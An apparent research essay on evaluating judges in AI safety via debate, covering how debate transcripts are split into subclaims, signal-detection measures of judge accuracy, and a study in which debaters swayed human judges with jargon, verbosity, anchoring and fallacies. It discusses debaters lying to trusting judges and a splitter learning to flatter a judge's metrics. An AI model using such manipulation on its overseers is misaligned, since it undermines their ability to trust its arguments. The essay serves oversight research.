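DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore, but about one in nine did not follow from the source. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims did, but they missed 44% of the checkable information. Claimify had the best balance between coverage and faithfulness to the source. However, its developers also designed the test, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring, with people checking samples.

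In a debate, these omissions could easily affect one side more than the other. If one debater argues from measurements and the other from forecasts, a method that keeps only facts that can be firmly checked will keep the first debater's case and discard much of the second's. The fact-checking studies can't show how often this would happen, because their texts don't have two sides.

### How the split changes the score

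Fact-checking researchers have measured how the split affects the final result. Typically, one model splits a text, a second model checks each piece against evidence, and a rule combines the results into a decision about the whole text.

Hu and colleagues compared checking claims from Wikipedia whole with checking them in pieces. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones. MiniCheck, a strong checker, scored 80.0% on whole claims but 71.1% after FActScore's method split them into an average of 3.9 pieces. The same split raised the score of a weaker checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%.

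They explain the difference as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, where *k*ₒ is the complexity of the original and *k*₍d₎ is the lower complexity of the pieces. Let *e* be the chance of an error from misleading evidence when the checker sees the whole text. Let *E* be the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and finding evidence for every piece. The gain from splitting is then:

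gain = *A*(*k*₍d₎) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 85% on the pieces gains about six percentage points overall. A strong checker that goes from 88% to 92% loses about five, because its small improvement on the pieces does not make up for the extra errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates separately, but another experiment fits this explanation. They combined one to nine sentences into a text and told a model exactly how many pieces to split it into. At every length, the best result came from using no more pieces than there were sentences.

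Other researchers have also found that finer splits are not reliably better. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes checkers that perform best on coarser claims than the usual methods produce.

The number of subclaims only partly explains why some splitting methods score better than others. In experiments by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 subclaims per text and VeriScore's produced 8.3. With the same model splitting the texts and the same checker, FActScore's method scored 65.5 and VeriScore's scored 69.8 on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. After the researchers trained the model to split better, it scored 71.8 with 8.1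 subclaims per text, almost the same number as VeriScore's method.

That training partly rewarded splits that led the checker to the right answer. This makes sense for a fact-checking system, but it would be a mistake when measuring a judge, because the splitter would learn to phrase claims in whatever way made that judge look accurate.

Akhter and colleagues show that the evidence supplied with each subclaim matters too. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and people marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. A language model scored 0.564 out of 1 when it judged the rumours whole. It scored 0.627 when given the subclaims with their correct labels and matching sentences, but 0.587 when the researchers repeated all the evidence after every subclaim. When they also replaced the correct labels with a model's guesses, the score dropped to about 0.44. A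 judge ruling on one subclaim may likewise do better with only the relevant evidence than with the full transcript.

All these checkers were language models, and nobody seems to have tested how one judge's score changes when the same debate is split in different ways. Until somebody does, experimenters who compare judges should at least fix the split in advance and use it for every judge. They could then repeat the comparison with a second split to see whether the same judge still scores highest.

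### Where the labels come from

A subclaim also needs a ground truth label. Min and colleagues count a fact as supported if Wikipedia supports it. They assume that whether Wikipedia supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold for that kind of text. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of it, depending on which model had written the biographies.

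The researchers still found problems when they looked closely at 30 "not supported" facts from one system. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotation errors, and one came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. Debates are likely to be harder, since they concern disputed questions and the facts don't all matter equally to the verdict.

A subclaim can also be "not supported" without being false, because the source may contain no evidence for or against it. Akhter and colleagues therefore had three doctoral students label their subclaims true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event. Their agreement on the shared sample, corrected for chance, was 0.81. The students marked 34% of the subclaims unverified and only 8% false, although 20% of the original rumours were false. So a false rumour usually contained pieces that were true or unverified.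 An experimenter who accepted only true or false labels would have to discard about a third of the subclaims.

When experts disagree about a label because they understood the sentence differently, the splitter should rewrite the sentence. If they disagree because one of them missed a document, they can both read it and label the sentence again. But experts sometimes know the same evidence and still disagree, and a majority vote would then penalise a judge for agreeing with a competent minority.

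Marro and colleagues discard a case when the human adjudicators can't resolve it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but discarding disputed claims would make a judge of debates look more accurate than they are, because those claims are probably among the hardest. An experimenter could leave them out of the accuracy score but report how many there were. The judge's confidence on them would still be useful, since a judge who is certain about something that divides experts is probably overconfident.

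Whoever assigns the labels shouldn't know the judge's verdict or, where possible, which debater made the claim. Inference steps also need labels from experts willing to assume the premises for the sake of argument. The agreement figures above cover only factual claims, and agreement about inference steps may be lower.

### A passage taken apart

Suppose the weld debater replies to the argument about the lorries as follows:

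> The lorries are a distraction. They crossed in March, and a painter had already photographed a hairline crack at that joint in January, so they can't have started it. That rules out overloading. The hollow probably halved the weld's strength, and no responsible owner would have left it in place.

A splitter who follows the conditions above might produce this list.

| | Entry | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
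| 1 | Lorries above the weight limit crossed the bridge in March. | Subclaim | True, from crossing records |
| 2 | A painter photographed the cracked joint in January. | Subclaim | True, from the dated photograph |
| 3 | The January photograph shows a hairline crack. | Subclaim | Disputed: one engineer sees a crack, another a scratch in the paint |
| 4 | If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the March lorries did not start the crack. | Inference step | Holds |
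| 5 | If the March lorries did not start the crack, overloading did not cause it. | Inference step | Fails: other overweight lorries may have crossed earlier |
| 6 | The hollow halved the strength of the weld (the debater says "probably"). | Subclaim | Unverified: nobody measured the loss |
| 7 | No responsible owner would have left the weld in place. | Value judgment | None |
| 8 | The owner knew about the hollow. | Implied subclaim | False: the owner never received the scan |

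The step in entry 4 holds even though the engineers disagree about entry 3, because the judge only has to consider what would follow if the photograph did show a crack. The step in entry 5 fails because the debater has not given a good reason for the conclusion, even though it is true that overloading did not cause the crack.

Someone else might merge entries 2 and 3, or leave out entry 8 because the debater never said it. A method that extracted only explicit factual claims would probably return entries 1, 2, 3 and 6. It would miss the failed step in entry 5 and the false suggestion in entry 8, so a judge who accepted both could still get a perfect score.

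## Measuring a judge's accuracy on subclaims

Once the subclaims have labels, an experimenter can test the judge on each one, so a single debate might provide a dozen judgments to score instead of one verdict. Andreea Zaman proposed this in *Can We Trust the Judge?* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong. In Zaman's design, the judge reads a debate, rates how true each subclaim is on a slider, and reports their confidence in each rating. An extra AI agent flags subclaims that seem designed to exploit cognitive biases. The judge then picks a winner, says how confident they are in that choice, and explains which subclaims seemed suspicious.

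Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Zaman had posted no follow-up on LessWrong by February 2026. Carro and colleagues scored verdicts in their October 2026 study of human judges. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* also focuses on the verdict, testing whether the winner changes when an advantage moves from one side to the other.

Zaman's measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people tell two kinds of things apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives examples including jurors, radiologists and factory inspectors. The measures therefore have well-known strengths and weaknesses, although nobody has tried them on the subclaims of an AI debate.

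### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a trusting judge and a sceptical judge rule on the same 40 subclaims, 20 of them true and 20 false. If the judges give their rulings on a slider, the experimenter counts any rating above the midpoint as accepting the subclaim.

| | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| True subclaims accepted | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False subclaims accepted | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
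| Hit rate (*H*) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate (*F*) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |

The hit rate is the share of true subclaims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false subclaims that the judge accepts. Both judges assess 28 out of 40 subclaims correctly, but a debater who tells three unrelated lies has a 78% chance of getting at least one past the trusting judge and a 49% chance with the sceptical judge. An honest debater has more trouble with the sceptical judge, who rejects two in five true subclaims.

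Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to assess subclaims from their readiness to accept them. It assumes that each subclaim seems more or less plausible to the judge, who accepts it if its plausibility is above a threshold, *k*. The plausibility of false subclaims follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plausibility of true subclaims follows the same distribution, except that the mean is higher by an amount called d′. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell true subclaims from false ones.

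Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and let *z* be the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a position. Then:

*H* = Φ(d′ − *k*) and *F* = Φ(−*k*)

It follows that *z*(*H*) = d′ − *k* and *z*(*F*) = −*k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the bar and leaves the sensitivity:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Response bias, c, is the distance between the judge's bar and the point halfway between the two means, which is *k* − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

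c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For the trusting judge, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 1.095 and c is −0.29. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting subclaims. The sceptical judge has the same d′ and a c of +0.29. The two judges are equally good at telling true subclaims from false ones, and differ only in how plausible a subclaim has to be before they accept it.

Bias and a low d′ need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists used to disagree about the same X-rays, partly because some were readier than others to report a problem. The remedy was to have them look through all the images with a low bar for reporting a problem, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high bar. Language models can also move their bar when asked. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) told three models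 that one kind of mistake was especially risky, and all three became more reluctant to give the answer that could lead to it. An instruction may therefore be enough to correct a judge who is too trusting, but a judge with a low d′ needs better evidence or more knowledge of the subject.

The two judges have the same accuracy only because half the subclaims are true. If 80% were true, the trusting judge would be 76% accurate and the sceptical judge 64%. If 80% were false, the figures would swap. In both cases, each judge's d′ and c would stay the same.

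A c of 0 is not always ideal either. Lecture slides from New York University show that a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards the more common answer. If 80% of subclaims are true, a judge with a d′ of 1.10 does best with a c of about −1.27. This judge would be 82% accurate but would accept 76% of the false subclaims. The c that gives the highest accuracy could therefore be far too low for someone supervising an AI system that may be lying.

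### A drop in accuracy taken apart

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used d′ and c to study language models that check another system's work. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. The models were always shown the evidence of any mistake. The researchers varied only how the reviews were labelled and how much explanation of the checks behind it came with each recommendation.

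When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models were 80% accurate without an account and 70% accurate with a detailed one. They caught nearly all the bad recommendations either way, but the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60% with the account. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad had not changed, since d′ was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it. The models' c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as a "yes", so a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject.

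The increase in wrong rejections is clear, but the finding about ability depends on very few judgments. Based on the percentages, the models missed about four bad recommendations out of 285 without an account and none with a detailed one. A few answers can change d′ a lot when the rates are nearly perfect. If the models had missed the same four with the detailed account, d′ would have dropped to about 1.9.

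### What d′ means in percentages

In Zaman's post, a d′ of 1 means about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 means about 84%, but these percentages belong to different tasks. The 84% is right for a judge who rules on one claim at a time and has no response bias. The 75% is roughly right for a judge who sees a true claim next to a false one and must pick the true one.

| d′ | Ruling on one claim | Picking the true claim from a pair |
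|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

An unbiased judge who rules on one claim at a time is right with probability Φ(d′/2). With a pair, the judge can compare the two claims and pick the more plausible one. The difference in plausibility has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of being right is Φ(d′/√2).

The correction affects comparisons between studies. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments chose between a true statement and a false one. A judge who scored 76% on that task and 69% on single subclaims in another study could have the same ability in both.

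### Whether the judge knows when they are wrong

Zaman also wants to measure how well a judge's confidence separates their correct rulings from their mistakes. The UK AISI agenda's idea of giving more weight to confident raters only works if raters tend to be more confident when they are right, so it wouldn't help with a judge who was equally confident about everything.

The correlation between a judge's confidence and correctness reflects the judge's insight into their own mistakes, but Fleming (2017) points out in *HMeta-d* that it also depends on how good the judge is at the task and how confident they are in general. Two judges with equal insight could get different correlations because one found the claims easier.

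Meta-d′ is meant to solve this problem. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings as the real judge. The ideal judge bases both its ruling and its confidence on the same sense of how plausible a subclaim is, so it is very sure about a subclaim far from the bar and unsure about one close to it. Dividing meta-d′ by the judge's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the judge's confidence ratings reflect all the information behind its rulings, and a lower value means that they reflect only part of it. In one of Fleming's simulations, a judge with a d′ of 2 had an M-ratio of about 0.64 after he added noise to the confidence ratings but not to the rulings.

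To estimate meta-d′, the experimenter sorts the rulings by whether the subclaim was true, whether the judge accepted it, and how confident the judge was. Four levels of confidence give 16 counts. The experimenter calculates d′ and c from the rulings as usual and keeps the bar at its observed position. A computer then tries different values of meta-d′ and different cut-offs between the confidence levels, three on each side of the bar. Each combination predicts how often each confidence level will appear among correct and incorrect rulings, and the computer searches for the combination that makes the observed counts most probable.

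An M-ratio can be higher than 1 if the judge learns something between making a ruling and rating their confidence. In a debate, this could happen if the judge ruled on a subclaim, read the opponent's reply, and then reported their confidence. The experimenter should therefore ask for the ruling and the confidence rating at the same time.

The M-ratio depends on how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not on calibration, though Zaman describes a ratio of around 0.8 as good calibration and one below 0.5 as poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. That person's confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but they are extremely overconfident when they are wrong. A debate judge could likewise have an excellent M-ratio and be far too confident overall.

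### How many rulings the measures need

The estimate of meta-d′ described above has seven unknowns, so a few dozen rulings are too few for it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this kind on existing data from people making two-way choices. He checked whether each measure gave similar results on odd- and even-numbered trials, and on different days. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative scores.

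| Trials used | d′, odd against even trials | Average of the 17 measures, odd against even trials | M-ratio, one day against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing individuals. If each debate has a dozen subclaims with clear labels, a judge would need to read about nine debates. Even then, the last column suggests that a judge with a high M-ratio one day may well have an ordinary one a few days later, so it would be unwise to select judges by their M-ratio.

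Comparing conditions is more promising than comparing people. Fleming's method estimates a group's average M-ratio directly and gives less weight to judges whose results are very uncertain. An experimenter could use it to test whether judges recognize their mistakes better after a debate than after consultancy, even if each judge read only a few transcripts.

Language models can supply far more rulings than people can. Servajean and Servajean collected 10,000 to 20,000 rulings from each of three models on each of three tasks, one of which was deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. The M-ratio was below 1 for every model on every task.

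The closest human comparison is probably judging news headlines. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, asked 500 Americans to judge 70 true and 70 false headlines and rate their confidence in each judgment. The average d′ was 1.82 and the average M-ratio was 0.86, so people were fairly good at the task and fairly aware of when they might be wrong. The least accurate quarter of participants did not have the lowest M-ratios. But nobody was arguing for the false headlines. A skilled debater might make a judge both more likely to accept a false claim and more confident in it, which could make the M-ratio much lower.

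### Scoring the slider

Turning a slider rating into a yes or no loses information, because a rating of 51 counts the same as a rating of 99. The Brier score keeps that information. For subclaims, it is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the judge's rating as a fraction of 100 and *o* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the judge in the bridge example rated the three true subclaims at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The judge gave 0.8 to the false story about the welder's certificate, 0.6 to the false strain readings and 0.2 to the false claim that an old weld cannot fail. The Brier score is 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. More than half of the error comes from the certificate. A count of mistakes would give the certificate and the strain readings equal weight, even though the judge was much more confident about the certificate.

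The Brier score also rewards honest ratings. A judge who thinks a subclaim is 70% likely to be true can expect the lowest penalty from a rating of 0.7.

However, this only works if the slider stands for a probability. Suppose a debater says that the hollow halved the strength of the weld, when the actual reduction was 45%. A judge who knows this might set a slider that runs from "false" to "true" close to "true", because the claim is nearly right. A judge who reads the slider as the probability that the exact statement is true would set it close to zero. It is unclear from Zaman's post which meaning is intended. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has judges give probabilities for competing answers, and the same instruction would suit subclaims. The separate question about confidence would then be largely redundant, since the probability's distance from 50% already shows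 how sure the judge is.

The Brier score gets worse if a judge can't tell true subclaims from false ones, leans towards one answer or is overconfident. It combines these effects in one number, whereas d′ and c separate discrimination from bias. It also depends on the proportion of subclaims that are true. If 80% are true, a judge who gives every subclaim a probability of 0.8 scores 0.16 without telling any of them apart. The Brier score is therefore best reported alongside d′ and c.

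### Small samples and perfect rates

Forty subclaims are enough to illustrate d′ and c but too few to measure them precisely. With the usual approximation for sampling error, the trusting judge's d′ of 1.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.9. The interval for c runs from about −0.7 to 0.1, so the experimenter could not be sure that this judge was trusting. With about 175 subclaims, the margins would shrink to roughly ±0.4 for d′ and ±0.2 for c.

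In a single debate, a judge may easily get every subclaim of one kind right, which can make d′ infinite. In the bridge example, the judge accepted all three true subclaims and two of the three false ones. The hit rate is 1, and because *z*(1) is infinite, so is d′. The usual remedy is to adjust the counts slightly. Chen and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The hit rate becomes 3.5/4, the false-alarm rate 2.5/4, and d′ 0.83. Another common rule replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of subclaims of that kind, and leaves the other rate unchanged. This gives a d′ of 0.54 for the same six rulings.

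Researchers should therefore choose the correction before anyone sees the data, which is easy to forget. The preregistered plan for *Knowing that you know that you know?*, a study of people's confidence in their own judgments, did not specify a correction, so the researchers had to choose one during analysis. Fleming's method avoids this problem for confidence ratings because it handles counts of zero without a correction.

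### When the model does not fit

The formula for d′ assumes that plausibility varies as much among true subclaims as among false ones. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect. If it is wrong, d′ changes when the judge raises or lowers the bar for calling a subclaim true, even though d′ is supposed to be independent of that bar.

Suppose plausibility varies one and a half times as much among true subclaims as among false ones. A judge could accept 80% of true subclaims and 40% of false ones, like the trusting judge, and have a d′ of about 1.1. If the same judge became stricter and accepted 57% and 11%, d′ would rise to about 1.4. The judge would seem to have become better at telling true subclaims from false ones, even though only its threshold for accepting them had changed.

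The experimenter can detect this problem from slider ratings but not from yes-or-no rulings. They calculate *H* and *F* at several cutoffs, counting ratings above 20 as acceptance, then ratings above 40, and so on, and plot *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). If the spreads are equal, the points lie close to a line with a slope of 1. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applied a similar check when measuring how well four language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The spreads were unequal, by amounts that varied between models. This is a good reason to keep Zaman's slider even if most of the analysis uses yes-or-no rulings.

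Subclaims also differ in difficulty. A judge who has a d′ of 3 on half the subclaims and guesses on the other half will have an overall d′ of about 1.15, almost the same as the two judges in the table, so the overall d′ can hide the guessing. Reporting d′ separately for different kinds of subclaim would help, but each kind then needs enough subclaims to estimate d′ well.

Response bias also depends on the material. Dobbs and colleagues found that Republicans leaned towards "true" for headlines that favoured their party, while Democrats showed little or no lean on the same headlines. Both groups leaned towards "false" for headlines that favoured Democrats. A single value of c for each person would have obscured these differences. In a debate, the debaters choose the subclaims, so a judge's d′ and c, like verdict accuracy, depend partly on the debaters.

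The rulings aren't independent either. If the judge wrongly decides that the scan of the weld is a forgery, they will probably reject everything the debater bases on it. One mistake then appears several times in the data, so the experimenter needs more subclaims than the usual sample-size formulas give.

Finally, the labels have to be correct. If 10% of the labels in the 40-subclaim example were wrong at random, the trusting judge's d′ would appear to be about 0.86 instead of 1.10. Labelling errors that follow a pattern can distort the results more. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that the confidence of more accurate models was less informative. Much of that result came from an automatic scorer biased by answer length, and the result disappeared once the researchers relabelled the answers.

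### Zaman's doubt

Zaman isn't sure that any of this helps with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Zaman suggests that d′ and meta-d′ may only be tools for analysing behaviour, useful for evaluating how well people oversee AI.

The doubt is reasonable, especially about meta-d′. A judge's insight into their own mistakes doesn't affect the debaters' reward unless somebody uses the confidence ratings to calculate that reward. Response bias is more directly connected to the reward, because a debater facing a trusting judge risks little by adding a few false subclaims and may win the debate by doing so.

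This suggests an experiment that would be affordable with language models as judges. Researchers could select judges with equally accurate verdicts but different values of c, train a separate pair of debaters against each one, and count the false subclaims in their later debates. If debaters lied more to the judges who were more trusting at the start, c would have predicted a difference that verdict accuracy could not. If they lied equally to all the judges, Zaman's doubt would look justified, at least for c.

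## Measuring cognitive bias in a judge's decisions

In the bridge debate, the judge wrongly accepted the claim that the welder held no certificate. Measures such as d′ and c reflect this mistake but not its cause. The judge may have misread a sentence, or may accept most of what debaters say. The judge may also have found the claim likely after working for a contractor who hired uncertified welders, or may have been swayed by the debater's impressive engineering language. Only the effect of the language is clearly a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that does not bear on whether the claim is true.

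### Separating bias from other errors

A misreading is usually a random error, and a general readiness to accept claims is response bias. Prior belief is harder to separate from cognitive bias, because two judges can weigh the evidence in the same way and still disagree. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose one judge starts with a 20% belief that the welder had no certificate and another starts with 60%. Both then hear evidence that is four times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false. The first judge should move to 50% and the second to 86%. The second judge would show confirmation bias only if they gave the evidence more weight because it fit what they already believed, or discounted evidence against that belief.

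Collecting more rulings on a single version of a debate can't separate these explanations. The experimenter needs two versions with the same evidence that differ in one feature of the presentation, and must assign judges to them at random. If 50% of judges accept the certificate story when the debater uses jargon and 35% accept it in plain words, the jargon has raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Random assignment makes trusting judges and former contractors about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Each judge should see only one version, since someone who has read both will probably notice what changed.

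The feature must also carry no information about whether a claim is true, and this requirement is easy to get wrong. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an effect called truthiness. In one experiment, people called more trivia statements true when a picture of the subject appeared alongside. One statement was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, and a picture of the nuts is no evidence either way. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, by contrast, credibility badges increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones. If a badge reflects how reliable a source is, a judge who responds to it is using evidence.

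### Detective stories with one side altered

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) applied this kind of test to AI debate, using four short detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the case, made an argument and gave a rebuttal. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

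The researchers first generated an ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. They applied each of four kinds of manipulation to the correct side in some versions and to the wrong side in others, with two variants of each. This gave 64 manipulated dialogues and four ordinary ones.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 read one dialogue, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus.

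The main analysis measures the pull of the manipulation separately from the truth. Let *Y* be 1 if the judge chooses Side A, which always spoke first, and 0 if the judge chooses Side B. Let *X* be +1 if the manipulation is on Side A, −1 if it is on Side B, and 0 in an ordinary debate. The model is:

logit *P*(*Y* = 1) = α + β*X*

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constant α reflects how much judges favour Side A in general, and β reflects how strongly the manipulation attracts them. Because *X* changes sign with the manipulated side, β is positive only if judges move towards the manipulation wherever it appears. To express this in percentage points, let σ convert log-odds back to a probability. The average shift is then:

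Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Liu and colleagues estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. In the fitted model, judges choose Side A 69.3% of the time when it has the manipulation and 52.0% when its opponent does. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = .002).

Overall verdict accuracy would not have shown this effect. The published percentages imply that judges were right in 51.4% of the ordinary debates and 51.5% of the manipulated ones. Accuracy was about 60% when the manipulation favoured the truth and about 43% when it favoured the falsehood, but it favoured each about equally often, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

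### How firm the result is

The researchers can say much less about each manipulation separately.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | *p*, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early reason as the standard for everything else | 74 | 9.2 points | .105 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of reasoning, such as a straw man or false dilemma | 76 | 7.1 points | .201 |
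| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 75 | 7.2 points | .201 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra reason | 72 | 11.1 points | .052 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant, and the differences between them are well within what chance would produce (*p* = .956). The groups were small, and with about 75 judges, a real shift of 8.6 points would reach significance only about one time in three. An experimenter would need roughly 250 judges per manipulation to have a good chance of detecting it.

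Another problem with the verbosity result is that the longer speeches included an extra reason with its own supporting facts. A judge who found them more convincing may have been responding sensibly to a stronger case. The other three manipulations average about 7.8 points, which on a rough calculation would still be distinguishable from zero.

A judge who notices that a debater has replaced a reasonable inference with a fallacious one should become less convinced. A shift of zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for fallacies too, and 7.1 points may understate the error.

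How Liu and colleagues selected the dialogues also affects the size of the result. Six language models judged every manipulated dialogue and the ordinary version of the same debate. The researchers kept a manipulated dialogue only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a random sample of jargon-filled speeches might have less effect. But nobody trained these debaters against human judges, and a debater with that training could find much more effective tricks.

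The results for the ordinary debates are also odd. In those debates, 70.8% of judges chose Side A, compared with 66.9% when Side A's speeches had the manipulation. So relative to the ordinary debates, the manipulation gained votes for Side B but not for Side A. The model assumes the manipulation is equally effective for either side, so it predicts that 61.0% of judges would choose Side A in the ordinary debates. The gap between the predicted and actual figures may be due to chance, since there were only four ordinary debates and only 72 judges read them.

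Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could reflect an advantage for the first speaker or harder debates in the second pair. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second. Running every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because the manipulation was on each side equally often in every story.

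Few judges noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% of the judges of manipulated debates correctly named the side responsible. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), which could mean that noticing the manipulation protected them. But they may also have called the side biased because they had just rejected it. Judges who were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as those who were not.

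### Finding the claims that moved

Liu and colleagues measured verdicts, so their results can't show which parts of an argument the manipulation made more believable. In one of their stories, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet steals a diamond necklace, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. One judge wrongly chose the colonel after reading a debate in which his accuser spoke at greater length. The judge said the pockets were better evidence of opportunity than the marks.

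This judge may have doubted that the marks placed the guest in the bedroom, or may have accepted a weak inference from having large pockets to stealing a necklace. The judge's rulings on individual claims and inference steps could show which of these happened. But the judge may also have ruled correctly on every claim and step and given the pockets too much weight, and a claim-level test would not detect that error.

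A claim-level version of the experiment would need some false subclaims. The debaters in the detective stories had to stick to the facts, so most of their factual statements should be true, and most of the judges' mistakes would be about inference steps. The experimenter could add false statements, then write a plain and a manipulated version of each subclaim. Some judges would see the plain version of a given subclaim and others the manipulated one, and each judge would see a mixture of the two across subclaims.

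The results could go into a regression that predicts whether a judge accepts a subclaim. Let *T* be +½ for a true subclaim and −½ for a false one, and let *M* be 1 for manipulated wording and 0 for plain wording. With *z* as in the formula for d′, the model is:

*z*[*P*(accept)] = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*M* + β₃*TM*

With this coding, the judge's sensitivity d′ is β₁ + β₃*M*, and the response bias c is −(β₀ + β₂*M*). So β₂ measures how far the manipulation shifts judges towards accepting subclaims, whether true or false, and β₃ measures how much it changes their ability to tell true subclaims from false ones. A negative β₃ means the manipulation makes judges worse at telling them apart.

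Suppose a judge, like the trusting judge described earlier, accepts 80% of true subclaims and 40% of false ones when the wording is plain. A manipulation could affect this judge in several ways.

| Effect of the manipulation | True subclaims accepted | False subclaims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain wording) | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| General shift towards acceptance (β₂ = 0.4, β₃ = 0) | 89% | 56% | 67% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
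| Loss of discrimination (β₂ = 0, β₃ = −0.6) | 71% | 52% | 59% | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| More belief in false subclaims only (β₂ = 0.2, β₃ = −0.4) | 80% | 56% | 62% | 0.70 | −0.49 |

Accuracy falls in every case, but the consequences for training differ. If the manipulation makes all subclaims more believable, both honest and dishonest debaters have a reason to use it, although a liar gains more here because the judge already accepted most true subclaims. Asking the judge to be stricter might undo much of the damage. If the manipulation makes only false subclaims more believable, it rewards lying directly, and a stricter judge would also reject more true subclaims. Removing the manipulation would be better in that case, perhaps by having someone restate each claim in plain words before the judge sees it.

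Detecting a loss of discrimination takes many more rulings than detecting a general shift. For a judge like this one, an experimenter would need about 360 rulings to have an 80% chance of detecting a β₂ of 0.4, and about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting a β₃ of that size. If each debate had a dozen subclaims, 1,400 rulings would take about 120 judges reading one debate each. At that rate, the 369 people in the detective study could have supplied more than 4,000 rulings instead of 369 verdicts.

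In practice, the rulings would not be independent, so the experimenter would need more of them, and the regression would need extra terms for judges and subclaims. Manipulating one claim may also affect rulings on others. For example, a judge impressed by the jargon in one claim may start to trust the same debater's plain claims, which would make the measured effect too small. The experimenter could check for this by including some debates with no manipulation.

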